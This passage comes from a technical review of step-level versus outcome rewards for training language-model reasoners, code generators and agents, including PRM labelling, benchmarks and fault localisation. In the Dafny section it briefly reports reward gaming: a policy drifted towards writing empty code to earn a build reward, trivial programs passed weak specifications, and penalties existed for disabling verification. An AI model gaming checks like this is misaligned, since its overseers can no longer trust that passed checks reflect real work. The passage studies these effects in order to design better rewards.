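of them, provided the remaining divergence is no more than 1. Solving for the distance H − t gives the critical horizon, which is roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps. With Δ² = 0.1 and a million results, it is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and only 32 for η = 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds fewer than seven steps even at η = 0.9.

Final results can blur the difference between right and wrong steps even when errors are never repaired. Suppose every later step is right 90% of the time and a single error ruins the result. A rollout that gets a step right with 50 more to come passes about 0.5% of the time, while one that gets it wrong never passes. A training program would need around 200 rollouts that got the step right to see one pass. If the later steps are always right, as in the simplified jacket problem, the number of them makes no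 difference.

Emadi also argues that sampling more rollouts per prompt helps only to a limited extent, because their results are correlated. He measured a correlation of about 0.49 on GSM8K, which made 16 rollouts equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. But independent samples from a fixed policy on one prompt are uncorrelated, so the figure presumably reflects differences between problems, with most rollouts failing on the hard ones. If so, the limit applies to averages over many problems, and extra rollouts still improve the estimate of a single prompt's pass rate.

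### Where to put the checks

Checking intermediate results reduces the number of later steps that can obscure a step's effect before it is measured. If every step obscures earlier effects equally, evenly spaced checks work best for the step whose effect is hardest to recover. With m checks in a process of H steps, the longest gap is then H/(m + 1) steps, rounded up. In a synthetic 20-step process, Emadi found a worst-case error of 0.41 with checks after steps 5, 10 and 15, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for three uneven schedules.

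If some steps preserve less of the divergence than others, each check should go as late as the number of available results allows. In one worked example with 50 steps, the early steps each preserve 60% of the divergence and the later ones 95%, and a single check at step 16 is enough under the formula. As the number of steps H grows, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to H/log H to keep the number of results needed polynomial in H.

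These schedules need some caution because the formula comes from a lower bound. A step inside the critical horizon may still be impossible to judge if the check is uninformative. The experiments on fading and placement used only synthetic chains. The main test of fading used chains built so that the bound would hold exactly, so the near-perfect fit confirms the algebra but doesn't show how fast the trace fades in a language model's reasoning.

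Adding up step labels as rewards can also give a high score to a chain that reaches a wrong answer. A policy that is right 99% of the time on each of 100 independent steps averages 99 correct steps, but gets the whole chain right only 37% of the time. Emadi scored 50 GSM8K rollouts with an automatic step checker and found eight that had a wrong answer although at least 80% of their steps passed. In six of those eight, every step passed, so the checker had missed the error. These results therefore reflect faulty labels as much as the problem with adding them up.

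### Why both results can hold

Emadi reconciles his bound with the equivalence theorem of Jia and colleagues by saying that coverage becomes exponentially poor in deep reasoning. This is true in the example where one error ruins the result. After 50 steps, only 0.5% of the earlier policy's rollouts are still free of errors, while all of a perfect policy's rollouts are, so the coverage ratio is about 194 and grows exponentially with length. The number of rollouts the theorem requires therefore also grows exponentially. Step labels help here because the learner can judge the early steps of every rollout without waiting for a rare one that passes.

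However, coverage can stay good when errors are repairable. In the three-state illustration, every state has at least a 10% chance of occurring after each step, so no other policy can visit any state more than ten times as often, however long the rollout is. The final result still reveals less about earlier steps, but those steps also affect it less. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, whether a step 110 steps from the end was right or wrong changes the pass rate by at most about 0.05 percentage points, so a learner that can't identify an error there can ignore it with almost no effect on the pass rate.

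The two papers also allow the learner different evidence. The lower bound counts only the information in final results, whereas the learner in the equivalence theorem can also use the intermediate states. It can learn which late states tend to lead to a pass, then judge earlier steps by the states they lead to. This again depends on recognising when two rollouts have reached the same state.

### The 2023 experiment

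In the best-known experimental comparison, Lightman and colleagues tested verifiers trained on step labels against verifiers trained on final results. Earlier work on grade-school maths had found that the two kinds of training led to similar performance. On a set of recent science and maths exam questions, their large step-trained verifier picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained one. But the two were trained on different data. The outcome-trained verifier had about ten times as many solutions, and the step-labelled set was heavily weighted towards convincing wrong answers.

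To remove this difference, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with the large PRM in place of human labellers. A small model wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained three series of verifiers on identical sets of these solutions. The first series used the PRM's labels for each step, the second used its label for each whole solution, and the third used a check of the final answer. Each verifier then picked one of 500 solutions to each test problem. The verifiers trained on step labels picked a correct solution most often at every training set size. Those trained on the PRM's whole-solution labels did better than those trained on answer checks, which mark solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

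For a correct solution, step labels and a whole-solution verdict contain the same information. For an incorrect one, the labels add the position of the first error, so the gap between the first two series is good evidence that this position is useful. The gap doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, which allows a large polynomial difference in the amount of data needed. Jia and colleagues suspect that gaps seen in practice come from the algorithms rather than from the information in the data, but an experiment with at most 200 solutions per problem can't distinguish between the two explanations.

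Like the 78.2% result, these comparisons concern only the choice among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, so each verifier ranked solutions much like those it had been trained on. Reinforcement learning would change the model and make its solutions less like that training data. The PRM's step scores were used only for ranking, so the position of an error had no effect on what the model wrote.

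## Defining and finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Lightman and colleagues found that verifiers chose better solutions when trained on the position of the first error. Labelling that position requires a definition of an error, and the automatic methods that replace human labellers often measure something slightly different.

### What a step label can mean

Step 3 of the jacket rollout is false because it takes 10% of 60 to be 0.6. The failure also originates there, because the wrong total follows from that step. The first false statement isn't always where the failure originates. If the policy had written in step 1 that 25% is a fifth, but still taken 20 off the price, the first false statement would be in step 1 and the failure would still originate in step 3.

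A label can also mark a step that lowers the chance of success, even if the step contains no mistake. Suppose the policy starts by combining the factors into one multiplier, 0.75 × 1.1 × 3 = 2.475. This is sound, since 80 × 2.475 is 198. But a policy that is poor at decimals might finish correctly from there only 10% of the time, compared with 25% from the start, so the step's advantage would be −0.15.

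Researchers use the name process reward model (PRM) both for models trained to predict whether a step is correct and for models trained to predict the chance of reaching a correct answer from that step. Only the second target depends on which policy continues the solution. A low score can therefore mean that the step is probably wrong or that a particular policy rarely recovers from it.

### Why labels stop at the first error

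Steps 4 and 5 of the jacket rollout inherit the error from step 3, so there is no single right way to label them. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats the correctness of such steps as undefined.

They therefore label prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix is the question plus the first t steps, and its label y_t is 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. The jacket rollout's five prefixes have the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Adding steps can't remove an error from a prefix, so the labels never fall:

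$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \cdots \le y_T$$

The first error is the step at which the prefix label changes from 0 to 1, and the label of the whole rollout is the largest of its prefix labels.

Self-correction complicates this. If the policy writes 0.6, notices the slip two lines later and goes on to reach 198, the prefix labels stay at 1 although the work is sound again. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPRM* that long reasoning contains many useful detours, and that a verifier which reads only the prefix mistakes them for first errors. In their test, a verifier without access to later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases and chose the wrong step in 37.6%. Access to later steps cut the rate of wrong choices to 15.7%. However, using later steps requires a finished solution, so a program can't score a step during generation without first completing the solution. It also loosens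 the definition of an error, because whether a step counts as one now depends partly on what the policy does afterwards.

### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, the dataset behind their process reward model (PRM), by having people label the steps in solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers could mark a step neutral if it was subtly misleading, or valid but a poor suggestion, which let the researchers decide later how to treat such cases. The researchers selected solutions that reached a wrong answer but were scored highly by their best PRM so far, since it must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation with a model as the labeller, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

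People also disagree about where the first error is. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each solution to a set of science and logic problems, then discuss their disagreements in two further rounds. The team discarded about 15% of all solutions, including those on which no two annotators agreed. Among the rest, one annotator still disagreed on 8% of the solutions that used inductive reasoning and 28% of those that mixed several kinds of logic. Each annotator needed about ten minutes per solution and earned $2 for it, so three labels cost at least $6 per solution.

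### Labels from repeated completion

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the person with a model that finishes the solution many times. To label step t, the program gives the model the question and steps 1 to t, samples K completions, and counts how many reach the known answer:

$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{\text{completions that reach the correct answer}}{K}$$

This fraction is the soft label. A hard label marks the step as correct if at least one completion succeeds, and as wrong otherwise.

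Suppose a policy that sometimes corrects its own errors generates eight completions from the jacket prefix that ends with the false tax of 0.6. Seven carry the 0.6 forward to 181.8, while one flags the tax as too small, recalculates it as 6 and reaches 198. The soft label for step 3 is 1/8, or 0.125. Its standard error is √(0.125 × 0.875/8), about 0.12, which is nearly as large as the estimate. An exact 95% confidence interval for the step value runs from 0.3% to 53%. Halving the standard error would take 32 completions. The hard label marks step 3 as correct because one completion recovered.

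That label is wrong because the model corrected the mistake later. Monte Carlo labelling can also make the opposite error and mark a sound step as wrong because later work fails. The policy solves the jacket problem a quarter of the time, so all eight completions from the correct step 2 fail with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%. When they do, the hard label marks step 2 as wrong. If the success rate from a sound step is only 5%, this happens 66% of the time.

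Sampling more completions makes a hard label less likely to mark a sound step as wrong, but more likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If the policy recovers from the wrong tax 10% of the time, the chance that at least one completion recovers is 57% with eight completions and 99.9% with 64. With unlimited sampling, the hard label would show only whether recovery is possible. The soft label would converge on the step value, which changes as the policy improves.

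*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones and found that they sometimes placed the first wrong step too early and sometimes too late. The human labels came from *ProcessBench* (2024), in which experts marked the first wrong step in each of 3,400 maths solutions or reported that there was none. For the Monte Carlo labels, four models each completed the solution eight times from every step. The labels were too early mostly on problems that the model usually failed. For the stronger Qwen model, they were too late mostly on problems that it usually solved.

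A larger model doesn't solve the problem. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels based on completions from seven Qwen models with PRM800K's human labels. The hard labels matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps, and a model with 32 billion weights produced no more accurate labels than one with 1.5 billion.

The method also takes a lot of computation, since eight completions for each of ten steps make 80 per solution. Binary search can reduce this because the prefix labels never go back from 1 to 0. For the jacket rollout, the program tests the first three steps and finds an error, then tests the first two and finds none, so step 3 is the first error. A ten-step solution with a wrong answer needs at most four such tests, or 32 completions. But each test has to be right. If a lucky recovery makes the first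 three steps look sound, the search moves on to steps 4 and 5 and never returns to step 3.

### Reducing the noise

Xie and colleagues deal with the two label errors separately. To stop wrong steps from getting credit, a second model checks whether a later step in each successful completion explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the completion counts as a failure. In the jacket example this removes the only success, so the hard label correctly marks step 3 as wrong. The F1 score against human labels (here the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose by 3.3 to 16.4 points, with the largest rise from 0.521 to 0.685. GPRM can excuse a step because of later reasoning, while this method treats a later correction as evidence against the step. The two can be reconciled by asking whether the step asserted something false or only tried out an approach.

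Sound steps mislabelled as errors are harder to identify, because a failed completion doesn't show that the earlier step was correct. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels, have it score every step, and replace any label that differs from its score by more than a set threshold. They then retrain the PRM and repeat the process.

They measured the effect on ProcessBench, which uses a different F1. A verifier must name the exact first error in a wrong solution and report no error in a correct one. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two groups, so a verifier that never reports an error scores 0. A PRM trained on plain hard labels scored 30.4. Filtering raised this to 44.3, and repeated relabelling raised it to 57.4. The researchers trust the PRM over the labels because, they argue, little noise remains after filtering. This explanation for the second gain is less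 well supported than the gain itself, because in their own comparison the filtered labels agreed with people on only 67% to 71% of steps.

SCAN avoids much of the noise by choosing which solutions to label. Ding and colleagues first measure the model's pass rate on each question. They run Monte Carlo labelling only on wrong solutions to questions that the model usually gets right, and accept its correct solutions to those questions without checking the steps. They also divide the soft label by the pass rate, capping the result at 1, so that a weak model's failures count less against a step. The jacket problem has a pass rate of 0.25, so a soft label of 0.25 after step 2 would become 1, and the 0.125 after step 3 would become 0.5. Because the estimated error often comes slightly after the real one, they use these adjusted labels for the last steps before the estimated error and hard labels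 elsewhere.

They report a ProcessBench F1 of 59.1, up from 19.9, using 6% of the inference compute of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling. Jia, Fang and colleagues list the same 19.9 for an untrained Qwen model used as a judge, so some of the gain may come from training a PRM at all. When they trained a PRM with SCAN on an older collection of solutions, it reached only 29.1, but Sun and colleagues measured 64.7 for a released SCAN model trained on a larger set. The choice of solutions may therefore matter as much as the adjustment of the labels.

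### Learning from final results alone

Jia, Fang and colleagues train a PRM without completions, using only whether each final answer is correct. They assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes contains an error. Their rule takes the maximum over prefixes instead of a sum over steps, so overestimates and underestimates can't cancel out.

But a PRM can still predict every result correctly without locating anything. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM can wait until then to report an error. This happened in preliminary experiments that took the maximum literally. The researchers therefore combine the error probabilities p_t for the prefixes into a weighted average:

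$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The weighted average is close to the maximum when α is small and close to a plain average when α is large. Suppose one PRM gives the jacket prefixes error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, while another gives 0.1 four times and then 0.9. The maximum is 0.9 for both, but with α = 1 the weighted average is 0.72 for the first and 0.39 for the second. Because the rollout is wrong, training penalises the second PRM more, which pushes it to flag the error earlier. Correct rollouts that begin with the same two steps keep it from flagging an error too early, because high error probabilities in a correct rollout add to the loss.

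The researchers prove that the true labels minimise the expected loss if α is small enough and sound prefixes don't appear disproportionately in wrong solutions. Their main experiments use α = 1, where no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another, so the formula is closer to an average than to a maximum. They chose this value by its score on the human-labelled MATH part of ProcessBench, so the method did use some information from step labels.

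With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 38.1 for the next-best method. A PRM of the same size trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 in Sun and colleagues' tests. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also concludes that step annotations are still particularly important for this benchmark.

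Some of the gap probably comes from correct answers with faulty reasoning, which break the assumption. *ProcessBench* reports a wrong step in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, in order of increasing difficulty. In a separate experiment, Jia, Fang and colleagues removed this noise by deriving whole-solution labels from PRM800K's human step labels. With α = 0.2, their method nearly matched a PRM trained on the step labels.

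### Verifiers that accept too many steps

Even careful step labels are unbalanced, because a wrong solution usually contains many sound steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. A PRM that labelled every step correct would be right about 73% of the time. The usual training loss treats each step separately, which can bias a PRM towards accepting doubtful steps.

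On PRMBench, a maths benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, Qwen-PRM-7B recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B, which writes an analysis before it judges a step, showed the opposite bias, recognising 52% of correct steps and 74% of wrong ones.

Agrawal and colleagues propose PRISM, a training method that compares a correct and an incorrect next step after the same prefix and trains the PRM to score the correct one higher. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers increased this to about 220,000 by treating later steps from a solution as wrong continuations of earlier prefixes. In the jacket problem, for example, "3 × 66 = 198" is true but doesn't follow directly from the discount. PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

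### How false alarms accumulate

A verifier that recognises 95% of correct steps can still mislocate the first error. The search checks steps in order and stops at the first one the verifier rejects, so a single false alarm, where the verifier rejects a correct step before the real error, gives the wrong location. If false alarms are independent, the chance of getting through n correct steps without one is 0.95ⁿ. The verifier must then also reject the wrong step to locate the error.

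| Sound steps before the error | No false alarm | Exact location, if it recognises 31% of errors | Exact location, if it recognises 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 28% | 81% |
| 10 | 60% | 19% | 54% |
| 20 | 36% | 11% | 32% |
| 50 | 8% | 2% | 7% |

If false alarms are independent across steps, only 36% of searches get through 20 sound steps without one. Raising this to 90% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. A stricter threshold for rejecting steps can reduce false alarms but also makes the verifier miss more real errors. The independence assumption may be too pessimistic, because if false alarms cluster in a few difficult solutions, more of the other solutions would have none.

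Errors in ProcessBench tend to occur early, often within the first few steps, so a verifier has few correct steps to flag wrongly before it reaches the error. The effect of accumulated false alarms is clearer in longer outputs. On the longest quarter of the agent runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy in locating the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower, while accuracy on individual steps fell by only 3.8 to 13.5 points.

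### Current results

Sun and colleagues tested PRMs and general language models on ProcessBench and LSR-Ben, their set of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. The table gives F1 scores. The three general models had extended reasoning switched on.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
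| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |

The best PRMs are close to the general models on maths but far behind on the other subjects. Most of them learned only from maths solutions, so their ProcessBench scores are weak evidence of how well they would supervise training in other subjects. Small differences between ProcessBench scores from different papers also mean little. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report 75.8 for their 14-billion-parameter GPRM and list 87.9 for o1-mini, a much older model than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but those figures come from different test runs.

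An F1 score also doesn't show whether a verifier tends to flag a step too early or miss the error. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the real error in 41.7% of LSR-Ben's wrong solutions, missed the error in 18.1%, and found the exact step in 40%. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM flagged a step too early in 16.6%, but missed the error in 56.7% and found the exact step in 27%. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the two mistakes about equally often and found the exact step in 51%.

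## Locating faults in code, proofs and agent runs

A verifier for maths solutions usually has to judge each step by reading it. Programs are easier to check because the verifier can run them, which also produces some diagnostic feedback without extra work. A failing test comes with an input, the expected output and the actual output. An exception, which halts a program when it attempts an invalid operation, comes with a line number and a short description. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code, for example that a reduced price is no higher than the original, and the program halts if the condition is false at that point. If one assertion holds and a later one fails, the fault probably took effect between them, so assertions work much like the intermediate checks that Emadi analyses.

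Most training runs discard this information. *VeRPO* (2026) describes the mainstream reward for code as a single pass or fail for the whole test suite. With this reward, a group of attempts that all fail gives no signal. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a software-engineering agent may still have debugged the program much better in some of those attempts than in others.

### The line that fails and the line at fault

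Suppose the policy writes a program for the jacket shop in which one function reads the discount from a form and another calculates the total. The first function expects "25" and returns an empty value when the form contains "25%". The program crashes only later, when the second function multiplies the price by the empty value, and Python reports that line. Python also lists the function calls that were still in progress when the program crashed, but the faulty function had already finished, so it isn't on the list.

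A wrong answer without a crash gives no line number at all. Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *FLARE*, describe the traditional way to look for such a fault, called spectrum-based fault localisation, which compares the lines that passing and failing tests run. A line is suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests mostly don't. One standard measure is the Ochiai score:

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{e_f}{\sqrt{(e_f + n_f)(e_f + e_p)}}$$

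Here e_f is the number of failing tests that run the line, n_f is the number of failing tests that don't, and e_p is the number of passing tests that run it.

The program in the table below gives 181.8 for the jacket sale because line 3 divides by 1000 instead of 100. Suppose the verifier has five tests. The jacket sale and one other taxed sale fail. Two untaxed sales pass because they skip line 3, and a taxed sale with a 100% discount passes because the tax on a price of zero is zero.

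| Line | Code | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `reduced = price * (100 - discount) / 100` | 2 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 2 | `if tax > 0:` | 2 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 3 | `reduced = reduced + reduced * tax / 1000` | 2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 4 | `return reduced * quantity` | 2 | 3 | 0.63 |

Line 3 scores 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82, and the lines that every test runs score 2/√(2 × 5), or 0.63. The method finds the fault here only because two of the tests use untaxed sales. Without them, all four lines would score 0.82. If every test failed, every line that all the tests run would score 1, so the method is least useful for a policy whose programs fail every test.

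Ochiai can also rank the wrong line first when a fault takes effect on a different line from the one that contains it. Suppose the program calculated the tax rate in its first line, wrongly dividing by 1000, and line 3 applied that rate correctly. The same tests would fail and line 3 would still rank first, because the faulty division makes no difference when the tax is zero.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to use the same test results, which is to reward a program with the fraction of tests it passes. The program above would receive 0.6 instead of 0. But a program that left out tax would pass the same three tests and also receive 0.6, so this reward can't distinguish a wrong constant from a missing calculation.

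### Predicting the faulty line

Some faults are in lines that every test runs. Yao and colleagues give the example of a program that must choose foods within a calorie budget to maximise the smallest of three vitamin totals. A language model wrote a program with a separate table for each vitamin, so it could use the whole budget three times, on three different sets of foods. A failing test could show that the answer was wrong, but not that the fault was in the line that set up the tables. Ochiai would give this line the same score as every other line that all the tests run.

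FLARE handles such cases with a small diagnostic model that scores each line for suspicion without running the program. It relies on earlier findings that language models tend to be less confident when they write buggy code. For each unit of code, such as a variable name or an operator, the diagnostic model receives the unit, its grammatical type and the probability the language model assigned to it. If a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, its probability is their product, about 0.41. The diagnostic model processes the whole program at once, so code elsewhere can raise a unit's score. A line's score is the highest score of any unit on it, because an average would dilute the score of one faulty unit among many sound ones.

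Yao and colleagues trained the diagnostic model on 10,504 buggy programs written by 11 language models, where the location of each fault was known. Training took about ten minutes on one graphics card. On 100 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, the model ranked the faulty line first 67% of the time and in the top ten 89% of the time. A language model asked to name the faulty line put it first 51% of the time. The best earlier method reached 63%, and with only 100 tasks, the four-point gap between it and the diagnostic model could be chance.

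FLARE then prompts a language model to repair the program, given the test feedback and one suspicious line. With GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, this solved 54.9% of tasks within five rounds, compared with 50.3% for test feedback alone and 50.9% for the suspicious line alone. The two complement each other because the test feedback describes the wrong behaviour and the line indicates where the fault may be. When FLARE generated a separate repair for each of the ten most suspicious lines, it solved 65.1%, compared with 58.3% for ten repairs based only on test feedback. Some of that larger gap may arise because naming a different line in each prompt also produces more varied repairs.

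Knowing where a fault was often wasn't enough to repair it. The researchers inspected 418 failures and judged that in 61% of them, the diagnostic model had found a useful region but the language model couldn't work out the right algorithm. These results are all for repair at test time, without changing any language model's weights. The method would take little extra compute during reinforcement learning, though, because a GRPO training program already records the token probabilities the method uses.

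### What a failed proof reports

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every input, whereas tests cover only some inputs. In the language Dafny, the programmer states what must be true before a piece of code runs (a precondition) and afterwards (a postcondition). A loop usually also needs an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies all of these.

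Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, trained a language model with this verifier's diagnostics, which include compilation errors, type errors, and the postcondition, assertion or invariant that the verifier could not prove. These diagnostics are more specific than a failing test, but they can still point to the wrong line. In one of Tan's examples, a program looks for the largest element of an array. The verifier could not prove the postcondition because the loop invariant was too weak, so the invariant needed to be fixed.

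Training proceeded in episodes of up to four attempts:

1. The policy receives a Dafny problem and returns the missing code in JSON, a structured text format.
2. The training program inserts the code into the Dafny file, builds it and runs the verifier.
3. If the attempt fails, the policy receives a retry prompt with the original problem, the latest failed program and its diagnostics. The prompt leaves out earlier attempts.
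4. The episode ends at the first success or after the fourth attempt.

A success on attempt t earns 0.75^(t−1), so the reward falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 over four attempts. A failed attempt earns 0.1 if the program builds, 0 if it doesn't, and −0.1 if the JSON is invalid. Changing the specification or switching off verification lowers the reward by 0.5, and overlong outputs lower it further. GRPO then compares the total rewards of four episodes on the same problem, so the diagnostics don't direct the weight update at any particular line, though they do help the policy write its next attempt.

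Tan used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, 919 training problems and 230 held-out ones. The policy went from solving 5.4% of the held-out problems within four attempts to solving 31.1%, after peaking at 32.5%. Much of the improvement was in basic form, with invalid JSON falling from about 70% of attempts to 1–2% and the share of programs that built rising from about 5% to 67%. The share of attempts that passed verification rose only from 1–2% to about 10%.

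The policy hardly learned to repair its programs. Of 320 logged validation episodes, it solved the problem on the first attempt in 87 and after a failure in only three of the other 233. In more than half of the logged training episodes that began with a failure, the policy later wrote empty or nearly empty code. The reward may encourage this, since a nearly empty program that builds receives 0.1, while an ambitious repair that doesn't build receives nothing.

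It isn't clear how much the diagnostics contributed. The thesis abstract compares the 31.1% with 9.7% for single-attempt training, but the 9.7% is the average reward of a much smaller model and includes partial credit for programs that only built. The useful comparison would be with the same four-attempt training without the messages, but that isn't among the three training runs in Tan's summary. Nearly all the successes came on the first attempt, before the policy had seen any diagnostics, so better first drafts explain most of the gain. The messages could still have helped indirectly by changing the episodes that the policy learned from.

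The verifier also reports no fault when the specification is too weak to rule out a wrong program. In an earlier run, the average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, partly because some specifications were easy to satisfy. One required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Tan removed many such problems before the four-attempt run.

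In a separate experiment with fixed weights, Tan built a system around the proof checker Lean that splits a problem into subgoals and revises failed proofs. It solved 69.2% of a pilot set, compared with 46.2% when the same model repaired its proofs directly. A model may therefore need help in acting on diagnostics as well as access to them. (What a message should contain is the subject of the next section.)

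### Exceptions during an agent's run

When an agent runs code over many turns, each error it receives is tied to a particular action. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated applications, is a common setting for such agents. The agent writes and runs Python for up to dozens of turns, and hidden tests then check the final state of the applications.

*Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses syntax errors and runtime exceptions to correct the advantages of individual steps. The final result still contributes to the advantage, so the policy has to complete the task as well as avoid errors. On AppWorld's harder test set, a 32-billion-parameter agent trained this way outperformed OpenAI's older o1 agent by 12.7% and the strongest earlier agent of its size trained with reinforcement learning by 3.7%.

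Exceptions don't reliably indicate mistakes. An agent can send money to the wrong person without triggering an exception, and it can trigger several harmlessly while learning how an unfamiliar function works. Pu and colleagues argue that extra signals such as exceptions mostly make up for sampling too few rollouts. For a task with a pass rate of 0.05, increasing the group from 8 rollouts to 32 raises the chance of getting both passes and failures from 34% to 81%. Their 14-billion-parameter agent, trained only on whether it completed each task, completed 86.9% of the tasks in AppWorld's normal test set and 67.6% in the harder one. It ranked first on the public leaderboard in February 2026.

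That is strong evidence that outcome rewards can be enough on this benchmark. It doesn't rule out a benefit from exceptions, because the model, the software around it and the interaction budget at test time all differed from those of competing agents. Groups of 32 rollouts also take about four times as much generation as groups of eight, so a developer with a small budget might still prefer to use the exceptions.

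### Finding the first mistake in an agent run

Many agent mistakes produce no error message, so someone has to read the run to find them. *AgentProcessBench* measures how well language models do this, using 1,000 agent runs whose 8,509 steps people labelled as correct, neutral or incorrect. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration and failures outside the agent's control, such as a missing web page. After a mistake, the annotators also labelled as incorrect every step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to an unrelated subtask.

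The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The labelling rule helps explain the gap. If a ten-step run goes wrong at step 4 and never recovers, steps 4 to 10 are all labelled incorrect. A verifier that marks only steps 6 to 10 as incorrect gets eight of the ten labels right but misses the first error. The 65.8% also includes error-free runs that the model correctly left unflagged, so accuracy on failed runs alone could be different.

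In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested failed runs separately and used longer runs. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 runs from software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. The best of six large models identified the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs, which averaged 28 steps, and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs, which averaged 35. On the bioinformatics runs, where failed runs averaged 12 steps, the best result was 63.2%. The models often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, found the exact step in 21.9% of the software-engineering failures and came within three steps in 48.7%.

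Early mistakes are hard to trace partly because they lead to many later ones. In the computer-use runs, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. In software engineering, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. The error-containing terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues later used for training had an average of 7.5 wrong steps each. A verifier that detects an obvious mistake has therefore often found a consequence of an earlier one.

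The most visible mistakes in an agent run are often consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all mistakes, but the model that classified them judged only 35% of these to be new errors, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. A false assumption about a file may look harmless when the agent makes it but cause an invalid command ten steps later. The last step of a failed run is also a poor guide to the fault, since about 84% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that was correct in itself.

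In TRAVERSE, a step counts as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. A verifier therefore has to work out what the agent had seen by then and judge the step on that alone. About 43% of the failed runs in the researchers' wider collection went wrong gradually, with no single decisive mistake to locate.

Even a correctly located first mistake may not explain the final result. Software-engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time after their first mistake, although in their reasoning they overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment, since failing tests and error reports can guide software-engineering agents to a fix. The high rate of overlooked mistakes is also a reason to be cautious about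 training methods that rely on a policy's own diagnosis to assign credit.

### Training a small verifier on failed runs

The same researchers trained a verifier called Scout to find mistakes in agent runs, starting from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the models it was compared with. In the first stage, Scout learned to imitate written analyses of 1,904 software-engineering and computer-use runs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote these analyses after being given the human labels, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels.

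The second stage used GRPO, with Scout itself as the policy. It wrote four analyses of each run and earned a reward for agreeing with the human labels. A simple average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps would have been easy to exploit, because calling every step correct would score 0.5 without finding a single mistake. The researchers therefore multiplied the two accuracies. For a failed run, the full reward is

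$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout recognises, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it recognises, and v is 1 if it correctly judges that the run contains a mistake. Suppose a run has 20 correct steps and four incorrect ones. If Scout recognises 18 and two of them, its reward is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3, or about 0.62. Calling every step correct earns 0. The last term gives Scout something to learn from before it can identify individual mistakes.

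This reward doesn't directly measure whether Scout finds the first mistake. One false alarm among 20 correct steps lowers R_c only from 1 to 0.95, even if it comes before the real mistake.

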